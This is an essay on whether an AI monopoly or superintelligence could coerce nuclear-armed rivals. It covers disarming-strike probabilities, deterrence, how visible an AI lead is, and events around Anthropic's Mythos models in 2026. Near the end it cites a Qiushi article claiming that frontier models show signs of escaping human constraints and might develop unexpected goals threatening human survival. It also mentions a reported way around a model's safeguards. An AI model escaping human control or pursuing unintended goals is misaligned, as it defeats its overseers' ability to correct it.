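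Someone who expects an AI monopoly to compel rivals can accept almost all of the nuclear record and still argue that AI is different. In their 2013 article, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellent threats are more likely to work when the challenger can seize the thing in dispute and can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly. An AI that could shut down an army's communications, or direct robots to occupy a port with few deaths on either side, might meet both well. No taboo would forbid its use, and fewer allies would object. The monopolist could also credibly threaten to use it over small matters, whereas no one believes such threats when they involve nuclear weapons. This is a good argument, and nothing in the nuclear record refutes it.

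AI might make nuclear threats easier to believe, too. Researchers presented British members of Parliament and members of the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. According to National Affairs' *Credible Threats*, a summary of new research, automating nuclear threats could make them more credible and people more willing to back down. A machine that will carry out a threat regardless removes the target's hope that a human will hesitate. But it also removes the leader's chance to reconsider, which is one reason governments have generally avoided such arrangements.

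The history of precise conventional weapons is less encouraging for the leader. By the 1990s the United States could bomb accurately, with few losses of its own and without breaking any taboo. Yet according to the lists in *Standoffs*, only three of its nine compellent threats between 1990 and 2001 succeeded, about the same rate as for countries without nuclear weapons. The Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, and Slobodan Milošević did not give way over Kosovo until NATO had bombed Serbia for 78 days. Nine threats are too few to prove much, and in several of these cases the United States could not take what it wanted without an expensive ground war. There is no real precedent for an AI that removed that obstacle.

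A weapon that spares civilians has much less power to terrify them. The leader would have to rely on denial, and a rival with nuclear weapons could respond to even a bloodless attack with a nuclear one.

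## Could superintelligence take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate?

A rival can answer an AI-enabled attack with nuclear weapons only if some of those weapons survive it. If its rulers know that a few missiles will get through, they can refuse to hand over their country, because the leading state could lose several cities by trying to enforce the demand. They are closer to Japan's position in August 1945 if they expect none to get through. Much of the dispute about AI and world domination therefore depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

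Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If deterrence survives, they argue, the winner won't rule the world. If it fails, the winner could soon be the only state with usable nuclear weapons and could demand tribute or annex territory. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, they described much the same three routes to disarming a rival as Pimpale does: destroying its weapons, cutting off its leaders or shooting down whatever it launched. An attacker could combine these, so none would have to work perfectly.

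### The case that it could

The idea is older than today's AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that mutually assured destruction was ending because the United States was becoming good enough at counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, to destroy Russia's long-range arsenal by surprise. In a 2017 article they wrote that states protect their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and that accurate missiles were defeating hardening while better sensors were defeating hiding. They were still making their case in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

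Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which cause much less fallout. In the commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) draws on Lieber and Press to estimate that a disarming strike might now kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. A lower death toll would weaken the kind of restraint Truman felt about using the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make such a strike possible. He thinks better sensors and analysis would find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Tiny drones would slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also allows for inventions nobody has thought of yet. As evidence on missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders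 stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. That rate is impressive against conventional explosives, but if the weapons had been nuclear, the remaining 1% would have meant about three nuclear explosions.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, by doing the work of engineers, lawyers and compliance staff. The leader in AI could then afford huge satellite networks and fleets of underwater drones to look for submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors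 in orbit. The rival's costs would not have fallen, so it would struggle to build new weapons fast enough to keep up.

His figures don't quite support this. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. The tenfold drop he forecasts would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. The two rocket companies whose accounts he examines spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold drop would have to come from parts and production. He gives only one example of such savings, though a good one, a satellite component that can sell for over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth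 of hardware.

A much richer leader might not need a favourable ratio, however. A state with an economy ten times the size of its rival's could spend five dollars to cancel each of the rival's dollars and still use a smaller share of its income. So the economic growth that Aschenbrenner forecasts might make missile defence affordable even if cheaper engineering alone would not. But the leader would need a great deal of growth. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

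### How good would the attack have to be?

American writers on this subject usually have China in mind as the target. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads. Suppose an attacker stops each warhead with probability s, whether by destroying it on the ground, blocking the order to launch it or shooting it down. Suppose also that the warheads' fates are independent, so that whether one gets through says nothing about the others. Then

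Average number that get through = 620 × (1 − s)

Chance that none gets through = s⁶²⁰

If s is 0.99, about six warheads get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.2%. If s is 0.999, the average falls to 0.6 and the chance that none gets through rises to 54%. For a 95% chance that none gets through, an attacker would have to reduce each warhead's chance of getting through to about 1 in 12,000.

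Stopping 99.9% of an arsenal is more plausible if the attacker has several layers, because no single layer then has to be nearly perfect. An attack that destroyed 90% of the warheads, blocked the launch of 90% of the rest and shot down 90% of those launched would stop 99.9% overall. Even then, the attacker would have only slightly better than even odds of suffering no nuclear explosion.

The independence assumption matters at least as much as the value of s, and dropping it can help either side. The attacker gains if the defender has a single weak point, such as one system that every launch order passes through, because disabling it would stop all the warheads together. The defender gains if the attacker's plan depends on a single mistake, such as a wrong belief about what its sensors can detect. The table shows both effects, using invented probabilities.

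| Assumption | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Each stopped with probability 0.99, independently | 6.2 | 0.2% |
| Each stopped with probability 0.999, independently | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% chance of stopping all 620, 1% chance of stopping none | 6.2 | 99% |
| As in the second row, but with a 10% chance of a shared flaw that lets a fifth of them through | 13 | 48% |

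The first and third rows have the same average, and each warhead has the same chance of being stopped. But in the third row the attacker almost always escapes unharmed, and when it doesn't, it faces the entire Chinese arsenal. The fourth row shows that a small chance of a flaw in the whole plan can matter more than great skill against each warhead. If that chance is 10%, the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed can't exceed 90%, however good its weapons are.

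China's real arsenal has weak points of this kind. Kristensen and colleagues think that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. Destroying a few storage sites could disable many warheads at once, so a surprise attack in peacetime is more promising than a calculation that treats the warheads as independent suggests. The total of 620 also overstates the threat to the American mainland, because it includes warheads for regional-range missiles and others that China has probably made for missiles it has not yet deployed. But the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. With s at 0.999, increasing the number of independent warheads from 620 to 1,000 lowers the chance that none gets through from 54% to 37%.

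The number of nuclear explosions a government would tolerate is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The government seems right about that difference, and Kroenig's theory of brinkmanship suggests that a state expecting less damage will run bigger risks. But a government that merely wants a rival's obedience can do without it, so obedience wouldn't be worth losing two cities. A government that believed the rival was about to build its own superintelligence might be more willing to accept that loss.

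### A plan that nobody can rehearse

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives the fullest argument against a reliable disarming strike in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He complains that discussion becomes impossible when people can imagine AGI having any capability, and compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. Fearon has no answer if AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in such a world.

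He therefore asks what even the greatest intelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It probably could not be sure that a disarming strike would work either, because thousands of steps would have to go right in a single attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same time.

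Ordinary statistics supports Fearon's point about testing. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and an attacker can't test its method against the real target at all. It could run simulations, and Fearon accepts that AGI might improve them, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the improved forecasts were right. Governments have trouble simulating even their own systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired American general Jack Shanahan, warns that no current model fully captures a nuclear command system in a real crisis. An attacker would have the harder task of modelling another country's system from stolen information.

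An untested plan can still work. The type of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was not tested before it was used, because its designers trusted the physics. But if it had failed, the Americans would have lost little more than a bomb, whereas a failed disarming strike could bring nuclear retaliation. Fearon's argument is therefore strong evidence that a cautious government would not attempt such a strike, and weaker evidence that the strike would fail.

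Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that combining the signals from many sensors to find every hidden weapon may be a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, however intelligent it is. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Such proofs usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker might manage with good approximations. But an approximation that missed too many weapons would leave the other side able to retaliate.

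Goldstein and Salib point out that the warheads themselves also can't be hacked directly, because they are primitive by modern standards and aren't connected to any network. They are less confident about the security of the systems that transmit launch orders. They don't claim to know whether superintelligence could prevent retaliation, and say that the two most common mistakes in writing about AI are underestimating how much it could change things and assuming it can do anything.

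Missile defences also wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by other means. Russia, which worries about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone that can travel very long distances. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could hide weapons at sea, in space or even inside the enemy's territory. If missile submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, states might put them in large lakes, where foreign navies could not follow. Some of these ideas may be impractical, but the attacker would have to rule out all of them.

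### Does better AI help the hider as much as the finder?

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman describes the problem as part of an old contest between hiders and finders. AI would help a finder sift data and spot faint traces of a submarine, but it would also help a hider make convincing decoys, feed false images into the finder's systems and build underwater drones that imitate submarines. In Ukraine, both armies already use large numbers of decoys to draw fire. Rehman expects the advantage to shift back and forth, so a decisive lead would be short-lived and hard to measure.

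His argument is convincing when both sides have advanced AI, but much less so when the finder has a monopoly on it, because the hider must then fool a superintelligence with inferior tools. A decoy that deceives human analysts might not deceive a system that can compare thousands of faint clues. This is a serious gap in the case for stable deterrence, since a monopoly is the situation that matters most here.

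Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many countermeasures need little technology. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive real launchers faster, and each measure gives the attacker more to check and more ways to be wrong. The attacker has to find nearly every weapon, so even crude measures help if there are enough of them. Still, netting that hides a launcher from today's satellites might not hide it from whatever a superintelligence invents.

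The threatened state also needs time to adapt its forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to strategic forces usually take very long, so a state might never catch up with an adversary whose science had suddenly accelerated. China's nuclear arsenal has roughly tripled in six years, from a Pentagon estimate in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, which is rapid by nuclear standards. At the pace Aschenbrenner forecasts, the attacker would make about sixty years of military progress in those six years.

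Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise when AI improves faster than a rival can adapt. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the US Navy was sometimes very good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviets were slow to respond. But US tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, and Washington did not use the advantage to dictate terms.

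How much warning a rival got would depend partly on how visible the leader's progress was. A government can't hide thousands of new interceptors in orbit or an ocean full of sensors, but it might hide software that makes much better use of data it already collects. The most dangerous breakthrough for a rival would be one that let the leader locate the rival's weapons without building anything new. The leader could attack while the breakthrough was still secret, but it couldn't use it to make the rival obey without revealing something about it, which would give the rival a reason to move its weapons.

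### What a threatened state would do

A state that feared losing its deterrent would probably start by building more weapons, spreading them out and keeping more of them ready to fire. Pimpale expects states to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. They might also negotiate limits or sabotage the leader's AI projects. He thinks fear of losing the deterrent would be enough to start all this before anyone had built the systems that threatened it.

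If the main danger were an attack on the leadership, the state could let other people launch its nuclear weapons. Britain already makes some provision for this by giving each of its missile submarines a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might delegate launch authority down the chain of command if it feared that drones could assassinate the president.

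For some governments this would be politically very hard. A dictator who lets his generals launch nuclear weapons gives them a power they could use against him. Xi Jinping has purged leaders of the force that operates China's land-based missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. China's leaders would have to weigh the risk of a foreign attack that might disarm them against the risk of a coup by an army they don't trust, and they are much more used to worrying about a coup.

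Automation avoids that choice. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Russia has reportedly kept it, in a semi-automatic form. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Goldstein and Salib imagine systems that would launch unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. They also describe a cruder threat, in which a weaker state would blow up a large hidden stockpile on its own soil and ruin the climate for everyone. No missile defence could stop that, since the bombs would never leave the country. But the threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would kill the state's own people first.

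AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a launch, because adversaries could fool them and there is almost no data on nuclear war to train them with. The United States and China have both committed to keeping humans in control. But Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and a state facing an AI monopoly would be in that position. Its system would not need sophisticated AI, since Perimeter dates from the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that governments have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means and have no way to enforce it.

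Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which might help a weak state as well as a strong one. The drawback is that a false alarm could start a war nobody wanted. The state leading in AI would share that risk, so it would put its own cities in more danger each time it increased pressure on a rival that used AI this way.

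These responses also mean that threatening a rival could make it harder to disarm. A disarming strike works best as a surprise, while China's warheads are in storage and its submarines in port. An ultimatum would give the rival strong reason to load its missiles, send its trucks into the countryside and tell its commanders what to do if the capital went silent. If the leader could disarm a rival only by surprise, it would lose that ability by issuing the threat. It could attack first and make its demands afterwards, but then it would be destroying the weapons by brute force and coercing only a country that had already lost them.

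An ultimatum would work better if the leader's advantage were so great that warning the rival made no difference. Pimpale describes something like this when he writes that a leader with such an advantage could "credibly threaten to win just about any war". That would take a far larger advantage than a successful surprise attack requires, and it would not guarantee control afterwards. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

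### Which demands would deterrence still protect against?

If some of the rival's weapons would survive, a state with superintelligence almost certainly couldn't force it to accept foreign control. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and Winter-Levy estimates that those two countries' combined economies are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. They still can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. This is why Fearon doubts that even enormous AI-driven growth would let a state conquer a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a country in North Korea's position would have needed a powerful ally to survive.

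The demand to give up nuclear weapons would fail for much the same reason, because those weapons allow the rival to refuse. South Africa did dismantle its bombs, but after its leaders came to feel less threatened.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, and nuclear brinkmanship to an auction in which each side's bid is the risk of war it will accept. The country leading in AI might be able to win every battle and still back down first if its rival cared more about the outcome. Rulers will usually accept more risk to ensure their own survival than foreigners will accept to remove them.

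It is less clear whether nuclear weapons could deter a demand to halt an AI programme. Such a demand does not directly threaten anyone's life or territory, and a government that threatened nuclear war over a data centre might not be believed. The leader could also damage the rival's computers by cyberattack without killing anyone, and repeat the attack whenever the rival rebuilt them. Nuclear deterrence gives weak protection against this kind of pressure, because no single attack would be worth a nuclear war. But if the rival believed the leader's growing advantage would eventually make the rival's missiles useless, it would see its own AI programme as part of its deterrent and might take very large risks to protect it. The result would depend heavily on what each side expected AI to do soon.

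The leader could win much more in disputes that the rival did not consider vital. The United States did not threaten nuclear war to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because American survival was not at stake. Goldstein and Salib think that nuclear powers can usually expect the side with better conventional forces to win a proxy war, so an AI leader could win many of them, and they expect it to start more. If the United States lost the AI race, they think, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and would lose the ability to police the globe.

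Fearon similarly thinks that AI could help its first users take or hold territory of marginal value to a nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AGI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance. A state with a monopoly would not face that problem at first, but it might still find it easier to protect its own friends than to conquer its rival's friends.

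Taiwan is the most dangerous case between these extremes. China considers the island part of its territory, so it might accept a higher risk of nuclear war over it than over most foreign disputes. An AI leader that wanted to stop a Chinese invasion would only need to deter China, which is easier than compelling it, and could use its better weapons to sink the invasion fleet. One that wanted China to renounce its claim permanently would be asking Chinese leaders to accept public humiliation on an issue they care about intensely.

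Countries without nuclear weapons would have the least protection. Only nine countries have them, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, and the rest must rely on an ally's weapons or on the leader's restraint. A nuclear power might risk war to save a close ally, but probably not a distant customer or client government. A patient leader that chose its targets carefully could therefore gain a great deal of territory, trade and influence at a nuclear rival's expense without disarming it.

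## Would a rival know it was beaten, and how long would the lead last?

A government can't give in to an advantage it doesn't know about. If an American AI could find every Chinese missile but China's leaders thought most of them were safe, they would refuse a demand as firmly as if the AI did not exist. Pape's formula uses the target's own estimate of its chance of resisting successfully, not the real odds. The leading state therefore has to convince its rival of its advantage while it is still ahead.

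### Seeing an AI lead

Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test because British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. An atomic explosion is about as clear a sign of a new weapon as there is, yet some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence, as Rehman recounts in his essay for the Modern War Institute.

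Rehman doubts that intelligence agencies will have anything like those filters for superintelligence. A rival would probably not know when the leader's AI had crossed the threshold or begun to improve itself quickly. The leader might be unsure too, because people could take a long time to agree that a system is superintelligent, especially if it doesn't think like a person. Governments have misjudged their rivals' technology before. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised the Americans in 1957, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models surprised them recently.

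Sarah Kreps explains in her chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that progress in AI is hard to observe because it lies in data, unpublished code and private computer clusters, and a developer can copy code, hide it or show only selected parts. She thinks governments could still learn something by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' electricity use. But these methods measure the resources put into AI, not its capabilities, so a rival might find out that the leader had trained an enormous model and still not know whether it could locate submarines.

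Kreps mainly fears that states will blunder into war during a long, murky period before AGI arrives, so she wants development to be quick and fairly open. Kokotajlo has also come to favour openness, though he wants to delay superintelligence. In "AI 2040", a plan he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China tell each other a great deal about their research so that neither feels it has to race. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. A state that hoped to dictate terms would have a more awkward problem, because it would want its rival to see its strength without learning how to catch up or defend itself.

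Announcing the lead would not achieve much. A state with a decisive advantage would like its rival to believe in it, but so would a state that was bluffing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington has an AI able to disarm China. If Washington would claim to have one either way, the claim leaves the probability at 20%. A demonstration is better evidence if a bluffer would have trouble faking it. Say that Washington would certainly give the demonstration if it had the AI, and could manage something equally impressive one time in ten if it did not. Then the probability rises to

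0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

A government might give up a valley at those odds, but it would think much harder before giving up its independence.

Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" makes announcements even less informative, since an official statement that America has superintelligence might now refer to a chatbot. Beijing's foreign ministry gave a polite, noncommittal response, saying it "attaches importance" to the new term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

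### Conceal or reveal

A demonstration also shows the rival what to defend against. In their 2020 article "Conceal or Reveal?", the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long describe the choice between revealing a secret capability to gain influence in peacetime and hiding it to keep an advantage for war.

How much a state loses by revealing a capability depends on how easily its rival can respond. During the Second World War the British read many of Germany's encrypted messages, but they could never have used this to threaten Hitler, because the Germans would have changed their ciphers. Stealth aircraft were harder to counter. In August 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could make aircraft very hard to see on radar, and critics complained that he had given the Soviet Union years of warning. But a rival could know that such aircraft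 existed without knowing how to detect them. In 1991 F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad through heavy air defences, and Iraq shot none of them down. Saddam Hussein had refused to leave Kuwait even though the technology had been public for a decade.

Many of the AI capabilities that people expect to be decisive look more like codebreaking than stealth. Secret access to the system carrying a rival's launch orders would be worth much less once the rival replaced that system. The leading state could not prove it had this access without risking it, and a sceptical general in Beijing could reasonably ask why a state able to disarm China would say so first.

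A leader whose AI kept producing new capabilities would partly escape this dilemma. It could expose one weakness in a rival's networks, let the rival repair it, and expose another the following week. Each demonstration would use up one method but not the ability to find more, and after a dozen the rival would have good reason to expect another. But the demonstrations would prove only the kind of strength on display. Repeatedly shutting down a ministry's email would humiliate the rival but give it little evidence that the leader could find a submarine.

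### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

A small, real example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to repair their own software under Project Glasswing.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, most of all in simulated attacks that take many steps. On one of the institute's simulated networks, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model ever did.

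Experts nevertheless disagreed about how big the advance was, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the scores were close because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the tests were too easy to separate two very good models. When Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, including newer and harder ones, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it.

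The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and cheaper, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

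It took about two months to settle roughly how good the model was, even though its maker wanted people to know and a government institute had tested it. A foreign intelligence service trying to judge a secret military system would have far less evidence. Project Glasswing also shows how disclosure reduces this kind of advantage, since attackers can no longer use a flaw once a company has repaired it.

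Anthropic kept models of this class restricted for only nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 along with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Within days the American government ordered it to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic believed the government had acted because it had discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*, 2026). About two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*,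 2026).

*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, by the Canadian journalist Rieger (2026), presented the order as raising the question, for foreigners, of who controls AI. Washington had shown that it could cut off its allies' companies almost overnight. But if Anthropic was right about the reason, the order was a security measure rather than coercion in Schelling's sense, because foreign users could do nothing to get their access back. China also had little to lose, since Anthropic does not offer its models there. The episode is a weak test of what a monopoly on decisive AI would achieve, because the lead was short, covered one skill and belonged to a company in a dispute with its own government.

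### How far ahead are the American models?

Anthropic's estimate of an American lead of at least several months dates from May 2026. By September a Chinese writer, 周力 (Zhou Li, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, was arguing that the gap kept narrowing. Zhou's evidence includes these results:

- Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, came fourth out of 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
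- DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in August, came close to the best closed models on a test of software engineering.
- GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, which put it above Mythos 5.

The CyberGym result is poor evidence that China caught up with Mythos in a few months. Epoch AI had already judged that the best models score about as high as the test allows, so it can't distinguish a very good model from a much better one. The Kimi result is more informative because Artificial Analysis ranks models on a wider range of abilities.

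Rankings of public models also leave out whatever companies are holding back. A comparison of the models on general release in May would have missed Mythos Preview. The Chinese developers Zhou describes publish the weights of their public models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and examine them. American officials can therefore study Chinese AI more easily than Chinese officials can study American AI, at least for public models. This evidence is consistent with an American lead of several months and perhaps more, but nobody outside the laboratories can say exactly how long the lead is, which is a problem for a state that wants rivals to fear it.

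### Could a few months be enough?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of two or three years could be decisive if AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2019, against the view that gradual progress would keep rivals roughly level. He argued that a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would probably have let a great power defeat everyone else. If a similar transformation happened 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years. He thinks leads of that length are fairly common today.

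He later found a mistake in this, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose the world has 100 important ideas a year and the leader is 300 ahead, which is a three-year lead. A decisive lead would be 30 years, or 3,000 ideas. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, the leader's 300 secret ideas give it a lead of less than four months. A decisive lead shrinks to three years, but that is still 3,000 ideas, so the speed-up alone has not brought the leader any closer. It still has to find and keep secret another 2,700.

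The time needed to collect those 2,700 ideas then depends on how much of the world's new knowledge the leader discovers and keeps to itself. The table shows these times.

| Share of new ideas that only the leader has | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 90% | 3 years | Under 4 months |

These figures assume a steady pace, no leaks and a rival with no secret ideas of its own, so they overstate the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo thinks a single company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Based on these figures, that is plausible if progress becomes nearly 100 times faster, but much less plausible if it becomes only 10 times faster.

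A country has a better chance than a company of gaining a decisive lead, because it can combine what several companies know. Christiano had disagreed with Kokotajlo about companies. But Kokotajlo quotes him as accepting that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Theft would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough to matter.

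A state that wanted its rivals to obey would also need its lead to last through the bargaining. Iraq had five and a half months between seizing Kuwait and the UN's deadline for withdrawal, and a demand to halt an AI programme would need years of enforcement. A state that expected to lead for only four months would be better placed to launch a sudden attack than to negotiate. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the arsenal was small for most of that time.

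### Having an invention and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to expect even a long lead to produce power slowly. As Rehman summarises Ding's argument for the Modern War Institute, technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, take years or decades to spread, and a state's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than inventing them first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because so many American firms and engineers learned to use new methods of machine production.

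In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to AGI. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which Stokes thinks might sometimes be unworkable. The AI would need to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives.

Ding's argument is persuasive about economies, where millions of people have to change how they work, but less so about cyberattacks, which a small team can launch from a data centre. Superintelligence might also speed up its own adoption by redesigning factories and training staff, which electricity could not do. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review notes that software turns ideas into capabilities unusually cheaply, but must eventually produce something outside software to become a strategic threat. Interceptors and underwater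 sensors would have to be built in factories and shipyards, where Ding's argument is strongest.

Slow adoption would hold back the rival as well. A country that stole the leader's best model would still need the chips to run it and people who knew what to do with it. So Ding's argument does not necessarily imply a shorter lead, but it does imply that the lead might look unimpressive from abroad for some time, and a rival watching for new weapons might see very few.

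### Do China's leaders believe in superintelligence?

A Chinese government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would be unlikely to surrender to a country that claimed to have it. Outsiders mostly have to infer the views of Xi Jinping and his colleagues from official articles and spending.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, much as Ding would recommend, and were not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If the constraints matter most, the developers might pursue AGI as hard as the Americans once they had enough chips.

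By August, CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley and might never be. Chinese company leaders have become more interested too. In November, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression was that Chinese companies took AGI seriously but did not yet expect superintelligence.

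The most striking official text is 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide, published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that the article may reflect only the journal's view and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

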